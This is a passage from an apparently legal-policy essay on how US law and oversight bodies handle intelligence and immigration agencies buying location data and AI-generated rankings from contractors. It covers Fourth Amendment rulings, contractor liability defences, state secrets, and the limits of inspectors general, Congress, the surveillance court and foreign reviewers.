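Now suppose the agency sends the firm a description of the people it is looking for and the phone identifiers of several suspects, then comments on a draft list, and the firm adjusts the model. The firm has made a search it would not otherwise have made, for the government's purposes and with its help. Under *Skinner*, a court could reasonably call the firm the government's agent, and a finding of joint action is also plausible. ICE's skip-tracing contracts look more like this than like a subscription, because ICE supplies the names and pays bonuses for people found. The firm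 will argue that it only wants to make money, and lower courts do consider whether a private searcher meant to help the authorities or to serve its own ends. But a contractor whose income depends on helping the authorities is doing both.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

EFF, a digital rights group, describes how data brokers collect location records from many phone apps and provide them to police. A 1986 statute stops phone companies and online services from simply giving the government their customers' records. A broker that bought its data from a weather app is usually neither, so the statute does not stop it from selling to an agency.

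Courts have not settled whether the Constitution does. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of a person's phone-mast records from a carrier. The Court went further in *Chatrie*, where police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the bank, and eventually received three names. On 29 June 2026 Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, held that this was a search even though it covered only two hours and a company held the records. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but relied on property law. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the warrant was valid.

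Google's records placed a phone to within 20 metres about every two minutes. That is impressively precise, as the opinion says, but it may not show which of two adjoining homes the phone was in.

In both cases the government had compelled a company to hand over data. *Surveillance for Sale* (Criminal Legal News, 2026) points out that neither ruling decided whether buying the same data is a search. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that it should count as one in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (2026). Under Kagan's reasoning, people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone, and they have even less idea that a flashlight or prayer app is selling their movements. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that it would be odd for the protection to vanish because the government paid. ICE has claimed that the Fourth Amendment does not matter when the data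 carries an advertising identifier instead of a phone number. This is a poor argument because an identifier recorded at the same address every night is easy to connect to a person.

The government's better argument is that a seller who is free to refuse is different from a company under court order, and that an agency buying data a hedge fund could also buy is arguably intruding no more than the fund. That argument is weaker if the agency gets something other customers do not, such as the right to run its own searches on the whole database.

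Buying only a ranking makes the constitutional claim harder still, because the agency never receives the location records. Justice Samuel Alito made a related point in a part of his dissent that no other justice joined. He wrote that Google gave the police a spreadsheet summarising facts about Chatrie's movements, and that Chatrie does not own those facts. A score is one step further from the records than a spreadsheet. But Kagan's main worry was that officials could pick whatever they wanted from a record of everyone's movements, and an agency that can have the whole record searched on request has much of that power even if it receives only a number. No court has ruled on this. Intelligence agencies would also argue that the warrant rule in *Chatrie* concerns officials looking for evidence of a crime.

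Congress has not settled the matter either. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2026 the dispute became part of the debate over renewing Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. Representative Warren Davidson proposed an amendment to ban buying location data that would otherwise require a warrant, according to his office's *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans' Data*. Critics quoted by Common Dreams objected that the House's renewal bill left the gap open. In April the House voted 261 to 111 to extend Section 702 into June, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). In July Laperruque and Ringrose were still urging Congress to pass the 2024 bill. Montana closed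 the gap for its own authorities in 2025. Congress has restricted brokers' sales of sensitive data to governments, but only to those of foreign adversaries such as China and Russia.

The remaining limits come from agency policy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data, though its staff needed special permission to search data about phones in the United States. In May 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework that adds safeguards for "sensitive" commercial data but does not require a court order.

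In Britain, by contrast, an intelligence service generally needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to keep or examine a bulk personal dataset, wherever the data came from. Amendments in 2024 eased the rules for data in which people have little expectation of privacy, but created a warrant for examining datasets that stay on another organisation's computers. A British agency therefore gains less by leaving the data with the firm, although one that buys only the firm's conclusions, without accessing the dataset, might still fall outside these rules.

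### What a contractor can plead

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for the wrongful acts of its employees. It does not cover independent contractors, and its exceptions include claims arising from combatant activities in wartime. Someone hurt by a contractor must therefore usually sue the contractor, which often argues that it was doing the government's work.

The oldest version of the defence that a contractor was acting for the government comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). A company built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away part of a family's land. The US Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because it had done what the government validly authorised and directed.

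In 2026 the Supreme Court made the *Yearsley* defence less valuable. Former detainees had sued GEO Group, which runs detention centres for ICE, over its work policies (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026). GEO relied on *Yearsley*, lost before the trial judge and tried to appeal at once. In *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), Justice Kagan explained that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, so the appeal had to wait for a final judgment. She added that *Yearsley* "will never shield unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*. For an AI contractor, having to wait to appeal may matter as much as the principle, because the firm may have to show how its model worked in pre-trial disclosure.

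*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gave manufacturers a different defence. A Marine pilot drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father claimed the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water. The Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

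A frontier model fits the *Boyle* defence badly, because nobody at an agency specifies how much weight the model should give to two phones being close together, and the developer could not state the figure either. The warning requirement is easier to meet. A developer that publishes a frank account of its model's known failures has probably given the government most of the warning *Boyle* requires.

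The combatant activities exception protects the government, but lower courts had extended it to contractors working under military command. The Supreme Court ended that in 2026 with *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a worker at an American base in Afghanistan built a bomb and blew himself up, badly wounding a soldier, Winston Hencely. Fluor, a contractor, was responsible for supervising him. It had relied on a sign-out system when base policy required an escort, and nobody noticed his absence for nearly an hour, according to FBT Gibbons' *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield*. By six votes to three, the justices let Hencely's negligence claims proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. They also rejected the argument that the federal government's war powers displace all state tort law in a war zone, as Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.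 On Faegre Drinker's reading in *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, *Boyle* now helps a contractor only where the government directed the conduct the claim is about.

The dissenters feared that such lawsuits would expose sensitive documents, pull service members away from their duties and discourage firms from supporting combat operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted*. These risks are real and would be greater for an intelligence contractor, whose whole task may be secret.

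*Hencely* should make AI mistakes harder for contractors to defend. An agency that tells a contractor to "rank likely threats" has not directed it to list a man because he lives next door to one. The contractor could reply that the agency chose the model knowing how often it errs, and so directed the errors too. This argument is stronger if the agency tested the model and accepted a stated error rate.

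### Secrets and standing

A claim that survives these defences may still fail because the evidence is secret. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold evidence where there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The report, which became public about half a century later, described maintenance failures and contained very little that looked secret.

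Only the government can claim this state secrets privilege, but a contractor can benefit from it. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government intervened and claimed the privilege, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. An older rule, from an 1876 case about a Civil War spy, bars courts from hearing disputes over secret espionage agreements.

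A plaintiff must first establish standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists who regularly spoke to likely targets of surveillance could not challenge Section 702 because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is closer to the neighbour's situation. TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly flagged 8,185 of them as potential matches. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The Court held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete injury, though their files contained the same false label. A firm that sells the neighbour's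 ranking to an agency has also passed it on, so he would have a fair argument for standing, though he would first have to find out about the sale.

### Two cases about interrogation contractors

The psychologists James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen designed the CIA's interrogation programme as contractors after the attacks of September 2001. Their company received $81 million. In 2015, two former prisoners and the family of Gul Rahman, who had died in CIA custody, sued Mitchell and Jessen for torture in *Salim v. Mitchell*. The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts for certain violations of international law.

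The defendants argued that they had only worked for the government and had not decided what happened to particular prisoners. Their lawyers cited the 1946 acquittal of a technician at a firm that had supplied poison gas to Nazi camps. The judge was not persuaded that the defendants had merely followed valid orders, and ruled that the case could go to trial. The parties settled on confidential terms in August 2017, a few weeks before the trial was due to start.

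The case got that far largely because the government, which had blocked earlier lawsuits of this kind, did not claim that the whole subject was secret. A Senate report had already made much of the evidence public in 2014. But in 2022 the Supreme Court barred another prisoner, on secrecy grounds, from obtaining the same two men's testimony about a CIA prison in Poland. The settlement also left unclear whether the company or the CIA paid, since the CIA had agreed in 2007 to cover the company's legal liabilities from the programme.

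CACI supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and a 2004 Army investigation found that its employees had taken part in the abuse there. CACI denies wrongdoing. In 2008 detainees sued the company in *Al Shimari v. CACI*, bringing 20 claims under the Alien Tort Statute and state tort law. According to Just Security, only two claims remained after sixteen years and five appeals: conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. In November 2024 a jury awarded each of three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all.

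An appeals court upheld the verdict on 12 March 2026. According to Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind*, part of the decision worried contractors generally because, to share the government's immunity, a firm would have had to prove specific government authorisation.

The victory lasted less than six months. In June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms. At most, the statute still supports claims for the three offences lawyers recognised in 1789: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the detainees argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy because it had pursued profit through cruelty and without a sovereign's authority. The Fourth Circuit nevertheless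 ordered the case dismissed on 28 August in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026). It also dismissed as moot CACI's claim that the United States should reimburse it for any judgment. Common Dreams reports that the three men have since asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict.

CACI therefore won because the statute no longer gave its victims a claim, not because it had acted for the government. *Salim* would fail today for the same reason. A foreigner injured by an AI contractor would now have to rely on state tort law. *Hencely* has made that easier, but the Abu Ghraib detainees' state-law claims had ended long before the Court decided it.

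### Private for one purpose, governmental for another

Critics of outsourcing complain that a firm can call itself private when someone asserts rights against it and still claim the government's immunity, as GEO Group has tried to do. In *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), a prisoner at a federal prison run by GEO sued its employees for neglecting his broken elbows. The Supreme Court rejected his constitutional claim because the employees worked for a private firm and he could sue them under state tort law. When detainees later sued GEO, partly under state law, the company argued that the government's authority protected it.

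GEO failed to end its case early, and after *Hencely* such arguments are risky for the firm. To use *Yearsley* or *Boyle*, a firm must show that the government directed its conduct. The same evidence helps to prove that the government compelled the conduct or took part in it. A firm working for a city's police may therefore expose itself to a claim under section 1983 by proving its defence. A firm working for the CIA doesn't run this risk, because under *Malesko* the victim has no constitutional damages claim against it. The complaint is therefore still accurate for federal contractors, but weaker for local ones.

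Some firms will be neither state actors nor immune. For example, a bonus for every person found encourages a firm to search hard but does not direct it to take any specific action. Ordinary tort law then applies, but it offers little to someone an agency has only watched. Negligence claims usually require physical injury or damage to property. The neighbour could sue for defamation, but the firm would reply that a score is an opinion. The law also gives some protection to people who report suspicions to the authorities in good faith.

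### One wrong ranking, four possible defendants

Suppose officers act on the list, break down the neighbour's door in Ohio and injure him. He now has a conventional injury. A data seller supplied the phone records and a developer supplied the model. An integrator, a firm that combines other firms' products into a working system, connected the records to the model and ran the system. The agency set the cut-off score and sent the officers.

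| Party | Its part in the mistake | Its best defence | His best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data seller | Delivered phone positions without their margin of error | It promised no accuracy and had no dealings with him | It knew that agencies used the data to find people |
| Model developer | Its model treated repeated closeness as association | It sold a general tool and never saw the case | It had adapted the model for this task |
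| Integrator | Never compared the two men's addresses | The agency approved the design | The agency did not tell it to skip the check |
| Agency | Acted on a score that nobody had examined | The choice of whom to pursue is a policy judgment | Its own rules required someone to verify the address |

Any one of the four could have prevented the raid, so each can truthfully say that another should have caught the mistake. The integrator has the weakest position, since only it saw how the data and the model worked together. The developer has the strongest position, unless its engineers had tuned the model to find suspects.

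The agency's defence is an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act for "discretionary functions", which covers choices based on public policy but not breaking a specific rule. The Supreme Court considered a similar mistake in *Martin v. United States* (2025). FBI agents had raided the wrong house in suburban Atlanta, and the agent in charge blamed his GPS. The justices revived the family's lawsuit but left the lower court to decide whether the exception applied.

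Even if he wins, dividing the fault can prevent him from recovering his full loss. Suppose a jury sets his loss at $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the agency, 25% to the integrator, 15% to the seller and 10% to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, he collects $500,000 if the exception protects the agency. If the integrator also proves that it followed the agency's directions, he collects $250,000. The firms' contracts may shift these costs among themselves and the agency, but that does not normally increase what he can recover.

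He also has to find out whom to sue. The officers at his door represent only the agency and may never have heard of the other three.

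## What the overseers can see

A man whose door was broken and who has four possible defendants to sue has little chance of tracing the ranking himself. Overseers might trace it for him because they have security clearances and legal powers that he lacks. Whether they succeed depends on who holds the records, whether anyone can explain the model's output, and whether the overseers still have enough members and staff to investigate.

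### The double black box

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, describes two barriers to oversight. One box is government secrecy, which hides operations from the public and most of Congress. The other is the AI model, because even its programmers generally cannot follow how it reaches a result. In a summary of the book published by Just Security, Deeks warns that the people making national security decisions will not fully understand how they reached them. An inspector who gains access to an ordinary secret programme can ask officials for their reasons, but if the officials relied on an opaque model, they may not know the reasons either.

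Deeks thinks this combination weakens four "public law values": officials should obey the law, work competently, answer for their mistakes and justify their decisions.

The threat to legality starts inside the agency, where lawyers need to know whether a model's training data includes anything the government collected without a necessary warrant. This is hard to trace when the agency trained the model and harder when a contractor did. Meanwhile, engineers make choices with legal consequences, such as which outcomes the model should favour. In the Miller Center excerpt, Deeks recalls an earlier failure that did not involve AI, in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) misunderstood how some NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court.

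Secrecy leaves fewer people to spot a bad idea, and few of those people understand AI. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, interviewed many officials who freely admitted that they did not understand the basic concepts of AI. Senior officials may approve whatever their technical staff propose.

Accountability weakens as more people take part in each decision. Using contractors weakens it further because freedom of information law does not apply to them and the public rarely sees their contracts.

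Officials can already use classification to avoid justifying a decision, and with AI they may be unable to justify it even in a closed session. A frontier model can write a fluent reason beside each name, but researchers have found that such explanations do not always match what produced the answer. Even an accurate explanation can mislead. For example, "frequent close contact with a suspect" would be a fair description of the neighbour's phone records, but it would not reveal that the neighbour and the suspect share a wall.

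### Responses to Deeks

At a panel on the book in September 2025, Martin Lederman of Georgetown University questioned whether accurate AI would differ in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. He has a point, because overseers have never been able to test every informant or intercept themselves. But they could question the analyst who assessed an informant's story. When a model ranks a million people, there is no analyst they can question about how each person was assessed.

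Lederman was more worried about the people inside the agencies. In his view, intelligence staff under the Trump administration must give the president the intelligence he wants or lose their jobs, so agency lawyers no longer restrain him. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota added that a president could use AI to monitor whether employees across the executive branch follow his priorities. If Rozenshtein is right, that monitoring could also discourage the whistleblowers that outside overseers rely on.

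In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, accepts Deeks's diagnosis but doubts some of her remedies. Patel points out that the notice rules Deeks would copy from covert action assume separate, identifiable events. A model that supports a battlefield headquarters may run all day, and Congress would have to decide which of its thousands of outputs should be reported. Patel also asks whether members would need simulations or case studies to understand such reports, and whether their staff could evaluate them.

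Patel is more hopeful about disclosure. The government has published redacted opinions of the surveillance court about programmes it had long kept secret, which suggests that it could release more about AI than it says it can. She also wanted agencies to publish summaries of the AI inventories that NSM-25 required, but that memorandum is no longer in force, so her proposal would need a new legal basis.

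### The intelligence committees

The head of each intelligence agency must keep the intelligence committees informed of the agency's work, including work that others do on its behalf. Contractors do not have this duty themselves. The committees can subpoena a company's documents and executives directly, but they must first know which company to ask. The majority party largely controls whether a committee issues a subpoena, and enforcing one against an unwilling firm can take months or years.

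For the purchased ranking, the agency might report a large new collection programme but omit the subscription that supplied some of the names. A committee that asked only about the agency's own models could get a truthful answer and still not learn about the firm. As Patel recounts from Deeks's book, Congress may not know whether officials used AI to write an important report, so it may not know which failures to investigate.

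Members often cannot share what they learn. In 2026 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had a secret court ruling on surveillance abuses and asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, so that the public could read it before Congress voted on the surveillance law. The administration refused, according to a 3 June letter to fellow senators from Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee (Wyden, 2026). Wyden could describe the ruling to colleagues only in a classified letter, which they had to visit a secure office to read.

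### Inspectors general

On paper, the inspector general of the intelligence community has the access that the committees lack. The law lets him speak to any employee or contractor in the community and gives him "direct access" to all the information he needs, whatever its classification. He can also subpoena documents from private parties. A developer that only licenses its model to a contractor may have no contract with an agency, so he would probably have to subpoena its records.

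In practice the Intelligence Community Inspector General depends on the people he inspects. In its latest published report, for the six months to 31 March 2026, his office complains of "substantive delays" and says it has no technical means of opening most records outside ODNI. It must often ask a unit of the agency concerned to find them, and the person under investigation may lead that unit. The office warns that this creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction". It issued no subpoenas in those six months.

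Twelve inspectors general share responsibility for the 18 members of the intelligence community. If two of them cannot agree on who should handle a case, even with the help of their joint forum, the question goes to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department concerned. The public report's list of ongoing projects includes one on the community's information sharing with private industry but none devoted to AI. It also includes an inspection of an undisclosed "sensitive" programme, which could involve AI. The office's earlier discussions with Congress about ODNI's use of AI led to several provisions in the intelligence authorisation act for 2026.

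The inspectors' independence has also weakened. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again. An inspector who finds that an agency misused a favoured AI system now has good reason to expect that he could be dismissed for publishing the finding.

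### The Government Accountability Office and the missing count

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Standard contract clauses let it examine a contractor's records that directly concern the contract. For commercial products, however, a firm generally does not have to create records it would not otherwise keep. Auditors could therefore read a supplier's invoices but might find no log of which data went into a particular ranking.

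The GAO can normally sue an agency that refuses it documents, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so its access there depends largely on the agencies' goodwill. The agencies long refused to let it do such work, but a later intelligence community directive created what GAO official Timothy DiNapoli called "a presumption of cooperation", according to FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016).

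The GAO used that access for a January 2014 report on contractors at eight civilian intelligence agencies, including the CIA. The agencies keep an annual inventory of their core contract personnel. The GAO found that in 37% of the records it reviewed, the agencies had no documents to support the number of personnel listed. In about a fifth of the records, they had misstated the money committed by more than 10%. They often justified a contract by citing unique expertise, but in 81 of 102 such records the contract papers contained no evidence that the government lacked that expertise. At a Senate hearing that June, Senator Thomas Carper complained that Congress did not have "the full picture" of which contractors were working for the intelligence agencies, or why.

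These figures are old, and the agencies may have improved their records since, but there appears to be no newer public audit of the inventory. The closest recent figure is from the Intelligence Community Inspector General, whose office says it oversees about 120,000 people and roughly $100 billion in spending. The 120,000 combines employees, contractors and military personnel, so it doesn't show how many are contractors. Spending records may not help much either, because independent accountants could not obtain enough evidence to give an opinion on ODNI's own accounts for 2025.

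A better headcount would still miss much of the AI work. If a firm replaces 200 contract analysts with a model and three engineers, the inventory shrinks by 197 people, even though the agency may depend more on the firm. The inventory may record nobody if the agency buys only a ranking.

### The surveillance court and the uncounted searches

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has looked more closely at the agencies' software than most overseers have. Each year it reviews the rules under which agencies collect foreigners' communications under Section 702 and search them for Americans. It can question the government and appoint outside experts. It has no general power over most collection abroad that falls outside the surveillance statute, or over data that agencies buy, so the neighbour's purchased phone records would probably never come before it.

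On 17 March 2026 the court approved the programme for another year but objected to tools that the agencies had built for processing intercepted messages, according to The American Prospect (2026), which relied on a *New York Times* report. The ruling is secret, so accounts of the tools are second-hand. They suggest, roughly, that an analyst runs a broad search, which the system records, and then applies a filter that narrows the results to particular people, who may be Americans. A direct search for an American would require approval, a written justification and a record. WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the filter let analysts reach the same messages without any of these.

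The missing records also distorted later checks. In October the FBI's director cited a compliance rate above 99% for the bureau's searches. An opinion article, Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that searches nobody logged as searches were missing from both the audits and the annual count. If so, the director's figure could be accurate for the logged searches while giving Congress no information about the others.

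Nothing published indicates that the filters used AI, but a frontier model would make the problem worse. The rules were written for analysts who type a name or an email address. An analyst who asks a model to "find the most worrying people in these messages" doesn't name anyone, but the model may read the messages of thousands of Americans to answer. Unless the rules count each of those readings as a search, the official number of searches could fall while surveillance expands.

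The episode supports Deeks's expectation that the court will examine technical tools, but offers less support for Patel's hope that disclosure will follow. The government published the court's previous annual opinion, of March 2025, on 12 September 2025 (ODNI, 2025). It did not release the 2026 ruling by 13 September, its own 180-day target. Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, and the ruling was still secret at the end of October. In an earlier letter, Wyden wrote that the administration had not fixed the problems and was considering an appeal instead.

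### What happened when Section 702 lapsed

Congress also had a chance to impose limits, because Section 702 was due to expire. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until April 2029, adding monthly ODNI reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans and criminal penalties for knowing violations. On 5 June the Senate refused by 52 to 47 to take up that bill, which also banned a central bank digital currency, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law lapsed the next day.

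The surveillance continued after the lapse. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explains that collection may continue until the court's annual approval ends, and that communications companies must still comply. The current approval ends on 17 March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted an early renewal, in case companies began refusing to comply.

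Some legislators want to renew the law before the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports a quick renewal, and Senator Mark Warner thinks it will pass only as part of a larger bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants. They say reform is more urgent because AI makes it cheap to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

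The lapse has changed oversight little so far because the court's existing rules remain in force. It could matter more after March. Without Section 702, the court would have no such programme to approve, and agencies might conduct some of their collection abroad under presidential authority instead, which the court does not supervise.

### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an executive branch watchdog with access to classified information. It may obtain records from any federal agency, but its main remit is counterterrorism, which would exclude many uses of AI by ICE. It cannot subpoena a private firm itself. A majority of its members must ask the Attorney General, who is part of the administration the board would be investigating, to issue the subpoena.

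The board has five seats and needs a quorum of three to conduct oversight business. In January 2025, President Trump removed three of its four members, all Democrats, including a chair who was already due to leave. One Republican, Beth Williams, remained, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The Record reports that without a quorum the board cannot open or close projects, but its staff may continue work that members had already approved.

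Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in their favour in May 2025, but in July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order during the appeal. The appeals court later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. That decision came in mid-2026 and expanded the president's power to remove officials, with few exceptions, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*.

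The privacy board's case returned to the appeals court in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports the argument of the members' lawyer that Congress showed it meant the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a clause from its founding statute. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but after *Slaughter* the court may hold that Congress could not protect the members even if it meant to.

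Even a victory in court might not give the board a quorum. Felten's term had ended, and the law let him stay on only until 29 January 2026, so the ruling could bring back only LeBlanc. With Williams, the board would then have at most two of the three members it needs, unless the Senate confirms others.

On 31 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board wrote to the European Commission asking it to examine whether *Slaughter* undermines an agreement that lets companies send personal data to the United States, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026). The letter concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but its reasoning also applies to the privacy board, since both depend on having members the president cannot dismiss at will.

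### The intelligence director's new job

On 4 October 2026 President Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the US intelligence chief, to lead a new AI task force that Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Force". The task force is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff.

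KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Clayton has argued publicly against a pause in AI development. He now promotes AI while controlling much of what overseers and the public learn about its use by intelligence agencies. The inspector general's reports go through him to Congress, and he helps settle the inspectors' disputes over jurisdiction. His office helps decide which surveillance court opinions become public. Under the House's renewal bill, his office would also have reviewed the FBI's searches.

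The director was not an independent overseer even before the appointment, because he leads the intelligence community and the president can dismiss him at will. He cannot dismiss the inspector general, whom only the president can remove. But the appointment gives him another reason to dislike bad news. If an inspector found that a purchased model had put hundreds of innocent people on watchlists, the report would embarrass both of Clayton's offices.

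The task force might also improve what the government knows about AI. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and its charter includes a review of how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The report should be ready around the beginning of February 2027. A single channel for reporting incidents would help overseers if inspectors general and the committees could also read the incident reports.

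### Overseers abroad

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review security or intelligence work in any federal department. It has the right to see almost everything a department possesses or controls, except cabinet secrets. That right does not cover records held only by a supplier, unless the department controls them.

In the early 2020s NSIRA examined how Canada's border agency selects air passengers for closer checks. One method compares data about each traveller with "scenarios", combinations of characteristics that officials associate with a threat such as terrorism or smuggling. Officers assess the people the computer selects and decide whom to refer for examination on arrival. NSIRA could read the scenarios and the records behind them. It found that the agency often could not justify linking a characteristic to a threat, which created a risk of discrimination.

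That is a good result for an overseer, but it depended on the tool being simple enough that reviewers could read each scenario and ask for the evidence behind it. A frontier model ranking the same passengers would have no such list of scenarios for reviewers to read. NSIRA has since begun a broader review of how federal agencies use AI in national security work, which should show how well its methods work on other AI systems.

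Another Canadian inquiry shows how a supplier's records can expose an agency's conduct. The federal police first told the privacy commissioner that they did not use Clearview AI, a private service that searches billions of photos taken from the internet, but later admitted that they did. In 2021 the commissioner concluded that the police had broken privacy law by collecting information from a firm that had gathered it unlawfully, and that they could not properly account for most of their searches.

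The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies, the TIB and the CTIVD. The TIB must approve the use of certain intrusive powers in advance, and its refusal is binding. These powers include some automated analysis of intercepted metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when) to identify people. The TIB judges the services' written requests, so it sees what they plan to do but not how a tool later performs. The CTIVD reviews the services' work during and after operations and has direct access to their systems. America's intelligence inspector general has a legal right to the same kind of access but mostly doesn't get it in practice.

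In 2022 the CTIVD published a review of commercial tools that the two Dutch services used to search many online sources at once, including leaked data. It concluded that the general legal power the services relied on did not provide enough safeguards for such intrusive tools. The CTIVD could review the tools even though private firms had made them, because the services' own officers were using them. If a firm had run the searches and sold only its conclusions, the CTIVD would have found much less on the services' computers.

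In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees the use of surveillance powers, supported by a panel of technical advisers and by judicial commissioners who approve warrants. He can demand information from public bodies and from companies that must assist with surveillance, but these companies probably don't include a firm that only sells an agency a ranking.

His office's best-known technical inspection concerned MI5, the domestic intelligence service. In 2019 MI5 reported serious problems with how it stored and deleted data in one of its systems. After an inspection, the commissioner found that MI5 had unlawfully held data obtained under warrants. Staff had known of the risks for years, but MI5 kept obtaining new warrants without disclosing those risks. The inspectors had strong access powers, but these didn't help while nobody told them where to look.

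Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined automated filtering in its 2015 report *Privacy and Security*. It took classified evidence on how GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, selects messages from bulk interception, and concluded that the agency was not reading everyone's communications. It also revealed that the agencies held large sets of personal data on people who were mostly of no interest to them. The committee relies on the agencies for its evidence, and ministers can withhold some of it. Members have complained that the Cabinet Office, part of the government they oversee, controls their staff and budget.

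None of these completed reviews tested a frontier model. The Dutch case is the closest to current American practice because the tools came from private suppliers. It suggests that overseers' direct access to the agency's systems works well until the processing moves to the firm.

### Three obstacles with different remedies

Suppose an inspector general investigates how the neighbour ended up on a list that an agency bought from a firm. He needs three facts, and a different obstacle keeps him from getting each one.

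| What he needs to know | Obstacle | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the agency bought a ranking | Secrecy | Direct access to classified purchase records | Testing the model |
| Which phone records the firm used, and how precise they were | Contracting | A contract term making the firm keep its logs and hand them over | A higher security clearance |
| Why closeness counted for so much | The model's opacity | Running the model again with both men's addresses added | Every document in the firm's files |

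These obstacles are separate problems, though Deeks's image of one box inside another can make them look like one. The filters in the surveillance court's dispute were apparently ordinary software that the agencies understood. The remedy was to log each use and publish the ruling, and research into how models work would not have helped. In the Canadian passenger review, secrecy was not an obstacle either, since the reviewers could read the scenarios, but the border agency lacked good reasons for them.

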